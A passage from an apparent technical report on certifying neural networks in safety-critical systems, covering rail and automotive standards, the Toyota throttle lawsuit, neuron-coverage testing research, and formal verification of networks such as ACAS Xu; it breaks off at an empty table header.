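The "not recommended" grade began as advice about automatic fault correction, a much narrower subject than neural networks. IEC (1997), a late draft of the software part of IEC 61508, contains an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The neighbouring entry, for systems that rearrange themselves after a failure, has the same grades. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reprints the part of the standard that explains the artificial intelligence entry. It describes systems that forecast and correct faults while the equipment is running, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. Its references are a 1986 conference paper and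 a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules people have written.

Engineers later read the entry as covering artificial intelligence in general. In a rail-industry paper, Milburn and Erskine (2019) reported that the guidance "positively" did not recommend AI above SIL 1. EN 50128 had a similar fault-correction entry, which EN 50716 widened to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so the broad reading is now correct for European railways. The "not recommended" grade applies at all four levels, including SIL 1, where IEC 61508 had been neutral.

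"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer could train a network for a SIL 2 function, record the reasons in the quality assurance plan and try to persuade the assessor. An annex of guidance shows what the developer would have to overcome. CENELEC treats building the model and the training algorithm as conventional software engineering, to which the usual requirements apply, and expects the same for the software that runs the finished network. The trained network itself has no such route. The annex lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently be expected to solve:

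- The training data must include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that trains will meet a situation the data do not represent.
- Nobody can tell what coverage the tests achieve, or supplement them with static analysis, because engineers cannot analyse the trained structure.
- Engineers use machine learning because it extends to cases that nobody specified in advance, which makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right function.
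- A small change to an image can completely change how a network classifies it, partly because the network has learned correlations and not causes.

The claim about analysis is too strong for networks as small as the low-altitude warning network, because an engineer can run those on every possible input. But it fits the networks a railway might actually want, such as one that recognises people on the track from camera images.

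CENELEC has since proposed an amendment. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a standards retailer's page on the April 2026 draft, the amendment is meant to clear up misunderstandings without changing the technical requirements. Comments were due by 26 June 2026, and the page lists publication for April 2027. The draft would limit the table of architecture techniques to functions that run on the railway, so a developer could use a language model to draft code or test cases without breaching the "not recommended" entry. The rules on support tools would still apply, with new advice to record the versions of any models and data that a tool relies on. The grade for machine learning in safety functions and the concerns about training data and analysis would stay the same, but the draft removes the 2023 annex's claim that products with machine learning were limited to industries without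 rigorous software verification.

Rail developers may still be able to avoid the grade. EN 50716 allows well-separated parts of a system to have different integrity levels, and it recommends a safety bag, in which an independent computer monitors the main one and stops it from doing anything unsafe. The monitor only has to check whether actions are safe, so engineers can often write it as a conventional program. If the monitor performs the whole safety function, the developer could argue for assigning the network Basic Integrity, where CENELEC makes no recommendation either way. This works only if engineers can define "unsafe" without the network. For example, a monitor cannot stop a train for a person on the track if only the network can detect the person.

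IEC 61508 also describes evidence that does not depend on reading the design. Its 1997 draft highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4. The part that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints allows developers to trust a software module based on its record in use if its specification is unchanged, it has had no safety-related failures, and its past use is known. For example, 300 successful runs support a failure rate below one in a hundred with 95% confidence, and 690,000 support a rate below one in a hundred thousand with 99.9% confidence. A frozen network could collect such a record. But EN 50716 does not list probabilistic testing among its techniques, so a rail developer would have to justify it as an alternative. The IEC and ISO have also published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469. Ladkin (2024) comments on that report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*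 and still calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

### ISO 26262 for cars

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It addresses harm from malfunctions, where an electronic system fails or behaves differently from its design. Part 6 covers software, from safety requirements through architecture, small units of code and integration to testing of the whole. Another part requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its source, the design that meets it and its verification.

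Its tables use only three grades, which mean highly recommended, recommended, and no recommendation for or against, so no method is graded "not recommended". Where a table offers alternatives, the developer chooses a suitable combination and justifies it. The tables have no entry for machine learning.

The architecture rules call for a clear hierarchy, components of limited size, small interfaces and few dependencies between components. Under the more detailed rules for units, each function should have one entry point and one exit point. Programmers should initialise variables, avoid or justify global variables, limit the use of pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), and avoid unconditional jumps and recursion, in which a function calls itself. The rules are meant to produce code that reviewers can follow and tools can analyse.

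Coverage becomes stricter with the automotive safety integrity level, but every measure is a recommendation.

| Coverage of units | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

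Statement coverage drops to "recommended" at the higher levels because branch coverage normally includes it. As in rail, the coverage tables set no minimum percentage.

A neural network could satisfy most of these rules without becoming any easier to understand, because the rules apply to the short program that runs it and not to its weights. The weights would be closest to ISO 26262's calibration data, such as the table of settings that adapts one engine-control program to several engines. Developers must specify and verify calibration data, but nobody can write a useful requirement for a single weight. The same problem arises when weights are treated as parameter data items in aviation.

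Developers can also split a requirement between independent components, a practice called ASIL decomposition. Two sufficiently independent components, each developed to ASIL B, can together meet an ASIL D requirement. Alternatively, one component can be developed to ASIL D and the other under ordinary quality management, which needs no ASIL evidence. A carmaker could use that second split to put a network behind a conventional checker, with the same limitation as the safety bag.

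### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

A car's emergency braking radar might pick up a strong reflection from a metal bridge where the road dips, causing the car to brake hard and the driver behind to run into it. If every component worked and the software met its requirements, there was no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address. ISO 21448, on safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of harm. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

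Under ISO 21448, engineers look for insufficiencies in the specification, such as a failure to consider bridges, and in the system's performance, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. They then look for the triggering conditions that turn an insufficiency into a hazard, including foreseeable misuse by the driver. To reduce the risk, they can improve the sensors, change the function, warn the driver, or narrow the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work.

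Engineers classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one, and they search for unknown ones by driving long distances, running simulations and varying conditions at random. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk meets criteria that the manufacturer sets and justifies. Manufacturers then keep monitoring vehicles in use, because some hazardous scenarios will appear only on the road.

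ISO 21448's approach fits neural networks better than anything in ISO 26262. A network that ignored the landing gear would have a performance insufficiency, and a gentle approach with the wheels up would be its triggering condition. Engineers could look for such a condition without examining the network's weights. But the search may miss it, and the method has no equivalent of finding a line of code that no requirement calls for. ISO 21448 supplements ISO 26262, so a carmaker still needs an argument that the trained component meets its safety requirements.

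### Who checks the work

An aircraft maker needs the aviation authority's approval, and the authority's engineers can examine the software evidence. In European rail, an assessor judges the software against EN 50716, and a safety authority decides whether the system may operate. European standards are voluntary in principle, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to follow it.

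No law specifically requires manufacturers to follow ISO 26262. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates afterwards. In Europe, authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. Some of the regulations they apply require manufacturers to explain the safety of complex electronics, and following ISO 26262 is one way to do so. Otherwise, the pressure to comply comes from contracts, because carmakers require compliance from their suppliers, and from lawsuits, where a claimant can use the standard as evidence of good practice.

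ISO 26262 also requires independent checks. At ASIL C, the functional safety assessor must come from outside the team, and at ASIL D from a part of the organisation with its own management and its own authority over release. The assessor can still work for the manufacturer. Outsiders might not see the evidence unless something goes wrong and a court orders the company to disclose it.

### The Toyota dispute

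In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car failed to slow down. It hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The Camry had an electronic throttle, in which software controls the engine's air supply based on the position of the accelerator pedal. Many other drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and Toyota recalled millions of cars for floor mats that could trap the pedal and for pedals that could stick.

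The regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers examined the throttle system's hardware and source code with analysis tools and mathematical models, and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings behind the dangerous incidents. The regulator concluded that the known causes were trapped and sticking pedals, and that drivers pressing the wrong pedal probably explained many of the other cases. But NASA wrote that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that the lack of proof that it had done so did not clear it.

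Bookout and Schwarz's family sued, and their experts had longer to examine the code. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, testified at the 2013 trial that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and that the watchdog meant to detect such failures could fail to do so. He also said that one throttle function was too complex to test in practice, and that the code contained more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules for car software. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the use of around ten thousand global variables. Both argued that the development process fell short of accepted practice for safety-critical software.

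Toyota denied that software had caused the crash. Its lawyers pointed out that nobody had shown such a memory fault occurring in Bookout's car or reproduced the failure under real driving conditions, and argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages, then began settling hundreds of other claims.

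The verdict does not establish that software caused the crash. Jurors decide on the balance of probabilities, the failure would have left no trace in memory, and the public cannot check the experts' reading of the confidential code. Toyota argued that no one had demonstrated such a failure, and NASA's search supported this. The claimants pointed to defects in the design and the process, which they said made such a failure possible and hard for Toyota's own tests to find. ISO 26262 did not exist when Toyota designed the car, but its rules on global variables, complexity and independent assessment concern the same weaknesses.

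Barr could make his case because he could read the code, follow the throttle task and identify a safeguard that did not cover that task. If a neural network controlled the throttle, an expert could examine the software that runs the network in the same way, but would find little in the weights to criticise or defend. Both sides would have to argue mainly from the training data, the tests and the crash.

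### The three sectors compared

| | Aviation (DO-178C) | Rail (EN 50716) | Cars (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Both directions between requirements, code and tests. Level D omits low-level requirements and code | Requirements, design, code and tests. Mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 | Each safety requirement to its source, design and verification |
| Coverage at the strictest level | Statement, decision and MC/DC | Branch with compound-condition or data-flow, or path, or a justified alternative | Branch and MC/DC highly recommended |
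| Coverage at the lowest level that calls for it | Statement (level C) | Statement (highly recommended at SIL 1) | Statement (highly recommended at ASIL A) |
| Review | Reviews of requirements, architecture and code against the level above | A verifier reports on each phase and a validator authorises release | Walk-throughs at ASIL A and inspections at ASIL B to D, highly recommended for units |
| Independence | Someone other than the producer checks 33 of 71 objectives at level A and 5 of 26 at level D | Verifier and validator separate from developers at every level. Outside assessor from SIL 1 | Assessor from outside the team at ASIL C, and from separate management at ASIL D |
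| Outside check | Aviation authority | Assessor, then safety authority | None specific to the standard |
| Machine learning | No entry | Not recommended at SIL 1 to 4 | No entry |

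## Experiments with coverage measures for neural networks

Developers can easily achieve full structural coverage of the code that runs a neural network, but doing so tells them almost nothing about how the network behaves. Since 2017, researchers have proposed replacing structural coverage with measures of activity inside the network, and others have tested whether these measures help find faults.

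### Full code coverage from two tests

The code that runs the low-altitude warning network fits in a few lines:

```
sum = constant of the last unit
repeat for each of the 8 units:
    total = constant + weight × height + weight × gear + weight × descent
    if total < 0, set total to 0
    add (total × this unit's weight in the last unit) to sum
sound the warning if sum > 0
```

One set of readings runs every line if it makes the warning sound and gives at least one unit a negative total. Adding a second set that leaves the warning silent completes decision coverage. Each decision has a single condition, so these two tests also achieve MC/DC. Two tests would also achieve this coverage for the network that learned to ignore the landing gear, because it runs the same lines with different numbers.

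Larger networks behave in the same way. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs exercised every line of code in each of 15 networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can be enough to do this. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) point out that a network can therefore meet the DO-178C coverage objectives, but that the result is not representative because the network's behaviour is in its weights. They conclude that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functions.

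### Measuring activity inside the network

Pei and colleagues proposed the first substitute, neuron coverage. (Researchers usually call the units of a network neurons.) It is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* in at least one test:

```
neuron coverage = |{ n : out(n, x) > t for at least one test x }| / |N|
```

Here *N* is the set of all units and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of unit *n* on test *x*. If the tests of the warning network turn on six of its eight first-layer units, neuron coverage of that layer is 75%. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the measure as an adaptation of statement coverage, with units in place of statements.

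Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted something finer than on or off. They run the whole training set through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each unit. They then divide that range into *k* equal sections, often 1,000 or 10,000, and count how many sections the tests reach:

```
k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all units) / (k × |N|)
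```

Outputs outside a unit's recorded range count as corner cases. Each unit has one such region above its range and one below, and neuron boundary coverage is the share of all these regions that the tests reach. Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the range. Top-*k* coverage is the share of units that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) imitates MC/DC most closely. It treats a unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. Sign-sign coverage of a pair of units requires two tests between which both units switch on or off and no other unit in the earlier layer switches. For the warning network, a tester might look for a change from one set of readings to another that turns on the third unit, leaves the other units in its layer as they were, and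 sets off the warning. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

The imitation is looser than it looks, because a condition that stays true in a program has not changed at all, whereas a unit that stays on can still change its output a great deal. That change may switch the later unit, as it does in Sun and colleagues' worked example. The earlier unit falls from 0.4 to 0, which by itself would lower the later unit's total from 0.8 to 0. The total actually falls to −14, because a neighbouring unit, which the definition counts as unchanged, has risen from 0 to 2. The pair of units counts as covered, although the two tests do not show the earlier unit switching the later one by itself.

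### Counting activation patterns

A stricter measure would cover every activation pattern, meaning every combination of units being on or off. Within one pattern, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a pattern resembles one path through a program. A network with *n* units has at most 2ⁿ patterns.

| Units | Largest possible number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 8 (first layer of the warning network) | 256 |
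| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

At a hundred tests a second, a computer would take about three hours to test all the patterns of 20 units. It could never test all those of a network with 300 units, which is still small.

The number of possible patterns can be much lower when a network has few inputs. Each of the warning network's eight first-layer units switches at a plane in the three-dimensional space of height, gear and descent rate. Eight planes divide that space into at most 93 regions, so at least 163 of the 256 patterns can never occur. But in a network that reads an image of several hundred pixels, 300 first-layer units could in principle take every pattern. Sun and colleagues call full coverage of patterns computationally intractable and offer their own measures as a compromise. One of their networks has layers of 67, 22 and 63 units, which makes 2,860 pairs between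 neighbouring layers and up to about 6 × 10⁴⁵ patterns.

Even testing an input from every pattern would not show that the network is right. The weighted sum can cross zero inside a pattern, so the warning may be correct at the tested readings and wrong at others nearby. A mathematical proof can cover all the inputs in a pattern at once.

### The founding experiments

Pei and colleagues used five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet), road images from a driving challenge, PDF files and Android apps. They tested three networks on each, with about 132,000 units in total. Ten random inputs covered 100% of the code but only between 0.3% and 33.1% of the units at a threshold of 0.75. The researchers took this as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of how thorough tests are, and it does show that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy.

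The paper's tool, DeepXplore, also generates tests. It alters an input step by step until one of the three networks disagrees with the others, while trying to turn on new units. A disagreement reveals an error even when the right answer isn't known, since at least one of the networks must be wrong. From 2,000 starting inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image, but steered right, into the guard rail, when the tool darkened the image.

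Those disagreements are real errors, but they are weak evidence for neuron coverage. In three runs on the digits, turning on the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The altered images differed more from the originals, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity and consider more valuable than many versions of the same error. They may be right, but distance from the original image doesn't show how many separate faults were found. The PDF networks also raise doubts about the measure, because the ordinary test files already covered 100% of their units and DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements in each.

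Ma and colleagues tested their finer measures on five image networks, ranging from 52 units to about 94,000. They compared the ordinary test images with a set twice as large, made by adding adversarial examples to those images. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network gives a wrong answer. These are their results for a digit network with 148 units and two methods of making adversarial examples, JSMA and CW.

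| Measure | Ordinary tests | With JSMA images | With CW images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection (*k* = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples, the original neuron coverage hardly changed but their own measures rose more, which they present as a sign that their measures can detect defects. However, adding 10,000 images of any kind can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged, and their comparison did not include a set enlarged with ordinary images. Experiments on conventional programs had already shown that much of the apparent value of coverage comes from the number of tests. The CW column is also a reason for caution, because 10,000 images made to fool the network did not change strong activation coverage at all.

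Sun and colleagues trained ten digit-recognition networks, each at least 97% accurate, and generated tests to satisfy their MC/DC-like measures. They reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. On VGG16, a large network that classifies photographs, they sampled 2,000 pairs of small groups of units, and between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial. The digit experiments searched for the smallest change to an image that would satisfy each condition. Such a search tends to find adversarial examples even without a coverage measure, so we can't tell from the percentages how much the measure contributed.

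### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers had early doubts about neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and that tests could still find errors after coverage was complete. Sun and colleagues had already noted that a few training inputs could reach 100%.

Three studies in 2020 tested the assumption directly. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards neuron coverage to two standard methods of generating adversarial examples. They then judged the resulting test sets by the defects the tests found, how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the categories. Sets with higher coverage did worse on all three.

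In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues compared tests generated to raise coverage with tests generated by following the gradient, the direction of change that increases the network's error fastest. The gradient tests uncovered more defects, and retraining on them improved robustness more. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and higher-resolution images and confirmed the result. It also found that retraining on gradient tests did not repair the defects that the coverage tests had uncovered, so the two methods find partly different defects.

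The largest of the three was *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues. They calculated 25 measures for 100 networks and found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Raising coverage did not make a network more robust.

These studies are better designed for the question than the founding experiments, and their results agree. But they mostly used coverage to generate tests and counted adversarial examples as the faults, whereas DO-178C uses coverage to check tests that engineers have already written from requirements. The experiments give no reason to think that neuron coverage works for that purpose, though nobody has shown that it is useless.

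Defenders of the approach have mostly accepted the criticism of the early measures and designed new ones. *NPC* (2022) extracted a graph of the units that matter most to each answer and measured how many paths through it the tests had taken. It reported that this measure responds to both natural errors and adversarial examples. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) agreed that high coverage does not indicate effective testing, and instead looked for the units most responsible for errors when an input changes slightly. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) argued that the mistake was looking at one unit at a time. Their measure uses the joint distribution of outputs across a whole layer, and they found that it correlated with the diversity of a set of tests. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) took a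 more favourable view of the older measures as well, and considered structural criteria likely candidates for certification procedures.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compares how several coverage measures vary with size and depth in ten image networks of 5 to 54 layers, which doesn't show whether the measures predict faults. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), uses its own experiments to challenge the layer-wide measure of Yuan and colleagues. It argues that the measure lacks two basic properties of code coverage, that adding a test never lowers the figure and that the order of the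 tests doesn't matter. A certification engineer would want both. If order mattered, two developers with identical tests could report different coverage.

### An uncovered unit does not lead to a requirement

Better correlations would not solve the whole problem for certification. When tests miss a line of a program, the engineer goes back to the requirements. Suppose instead that the tests never turn on the sixth unit of the warning network. No requirement mentions that unit, so the engineer cannot tell whether a test is missing. The engineer could search for readings that turn the unit on and add them to the tests, but this would raise coverage to 100% without explaining what the unit is for. Deleting the unit would leave every test result the same, but it might change the warning for untested readings.

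In a network this small, the engineer can use the unit's three weights and its constant to calculate exactly which combinations of height, gear and descent rate turn it on, then check whether an aircraft ever meets them. For a network that detects runways in camera images, the same calculation gives a condition on thousands of pixel values, which is unlikely to match anything a person could name.

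Full coverage can also hide a missing function. Suppose training left the gear weights at zero in all eight units. A gentle approach with the wheels up would then produce exactly the same totals as one with the wheels down. Neuron coverage, the finer measures and sign-sign coverage all depend only on those totals, so adding the wheels-up case to tests that already include the wheels-down case would not raise any of them, even though only the wheels-up case would expose the fault. Structural coverage of a program cannot reveal a forgotten condition either, but the program's tests come from a requirement that mentions the landing gear. A runway detector has no comparably specific requirement from which engineers can derive tests, and coverage measures cannot supply one.

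### Whether authorities give credit for it

There is no public record of an aviation authority accepting neuron coverage, or any of its successors, in place of structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what EASA and the FAA ask of learned systems, and neither list includes such a measure. EASA's objectives concern data quality, performance on independent test data, generalisation and robustness. The FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model, including data completeness, which means that the data must cover the range of valid inputs. This is also a form of coverage, but engineers can discuss a range of inputs with a pilot, unlike a list of units.

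The lack of an accepted measure matters least at level D, where DO-178C has no structural coverage objective, which is partly why Dmitriev and colleagues chose that level for their analysis. From level C upwards, an applicant would have to persuade the authority that some other activity finds unintended functions as well as coverage does in a conventional program. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

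## Mathematical proof of neural network behaviour

Engineers can prove that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, without measuring the activity inside the network. For the low-altitude warning, an engineer could try to prove that the warning sounds whenever the aircraft is on approach below 500 feet with its gear up, at any descent rate from 0 to 2,000 feet per minute. A program called a verifier searches the region for an input that violates the property. If it establishes that there is none, the property holds for every input in the region, including those nobody tested. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample, a set of readings to run through the network.

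The network that learned to ignore the landing gear would fail this check. The verifier would return a gentle approach with the wheels up as a counterexample, even if no recorded flight contained such an approach, but only because the engineer wrote a property that includes the gear.

### How a verifier works

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) traces the main difficulty of verification to rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative total with zero. Standard methods for linear inequalities can check a property when each ReLU is fixed as on or off, but most networks have far too many on/off patterns to check one at a time. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

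A network with two inputs and two units shows the main methods:

```
output = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1
```

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.2. An exact search considers each on/off pattern of the two units. They cannot both be on, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs. With only the first on, the output is x1 − x2, and with only the second on, it is x2 − x1. Each of these differences is at most 1. With both off, the output is 0. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

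Bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of working through the patterns, which takes very little computation even for a large network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and adding the two upper limits gives a bound of 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once. A verifier that used only these intervals would have to return "unknown".

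Linear bounds do better because they keep the inputs in the formula. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding this limit for the two units gives:

```
output <= (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 - x1 + 1)/2 = 1
```

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact. In a network with many layers, each layer usually loosens the bound, so the final bound is often too loose again.

A verifier can then split the problem and calculate bounds for each part. In the example, cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 lowers the interval bound from 2 to 1.5 in both halves. Cutting x2 at 0.5 as well gives four squares, each with a bound of 1, which proves the property. The verifier could instead split on whether the first unit is on. If x1 is larger than x2, the second unit must be off, and the bound is again 1. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs, while splitting units usually suits larger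 ones.

This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier drops every part for which the bound proves the property and splits the rest, so it has to check every pattern only in the worst case. The best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds and run on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

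### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the early progress came from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft to turn when another comes too close. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics. Researchers trained 45 neural networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than 3 MB.

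Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

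Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that such testing cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. Their verifier extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the search into "on" and "off" cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

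They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on one.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
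| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tried | Ran out of time |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |
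| Three other checks for consistent advice in a region | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict, so they did not repair the networks. The counterexample after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Verification can show only that a network and a property disagree, so engineers have to decide which of them is wrong.

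The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Each tool had at most 116 seconds per combination, or six hours altogether. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since the winning tools ran on graphics processors.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

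The competition also covered far larger networks. Its organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers. Each question consisted of a network, a region, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions across the seven sets in the main track.

| Questions | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
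| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Small photographs, chosen for difficulty | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

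The number of weights does not predict how hard it is to prove something about a network. Every question about the largest network has been settled, while many about networks roughly a hundredth of its size have not. People chose the questions and sometimes removed those that a simple method could answer, so the success rates do not carry over to networks in general.

A proof can take much longer when it covers a larger region of inputs. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network kept the same advice when its inputs shifted slightly from chosen points. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds with a permitted shift of 0.01 and about four hours with a shift of 0.1.

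Researchers can also train a network to make proofs easier. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of a set of test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Across six networks trained this way, about 5% of 60,000 checks were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

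A proof also depends on the verifier being right, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly using an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck's record is encouraging, but it would not replace the tool qualification that aviation requires.

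Rounding is another weakness. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Reluplex rounded its own calculations and did not guarantee that its answers were sound. PyRAT, one of the competitors, accounts for rounding when run on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check.

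### Safety Nets

An exhaustive sweep can replace these methods if the number of inputs is finite and small enough. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied one to two open-source stand-ins for the next generation of collision-avoidance systems. One, HCAS, advises on turns, and the other, VCAS, on climbing and descending. A Safety Net combines a neural network with a lookup table that corrects its mistakes, and an engineer builds it in four steps:

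1. Choose a grid of values for each input, and take the correct advisory at every grid point from the original table.
2. Train the network on all the grid points.
3. Run the trained network on every point and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong.
4. In flight, round the readings to the nearest grid point. If the correction table has an entry for that point, use the entry, and otherwise use the network's answer.

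Neural networks are usually tested on data they have not seen. Here the network only has to compress a table that is already complete, so it is meant to memorise the data.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
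| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.) Because the correction tables contain every error, the combined system agrees with the original table at all 38.6 million grid points.

Christensen and colleagues claim that this fulfils or partly addresses eleven of EASA's draft objectives for machine learning. The claims differ in strength.

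| Objectives | Claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
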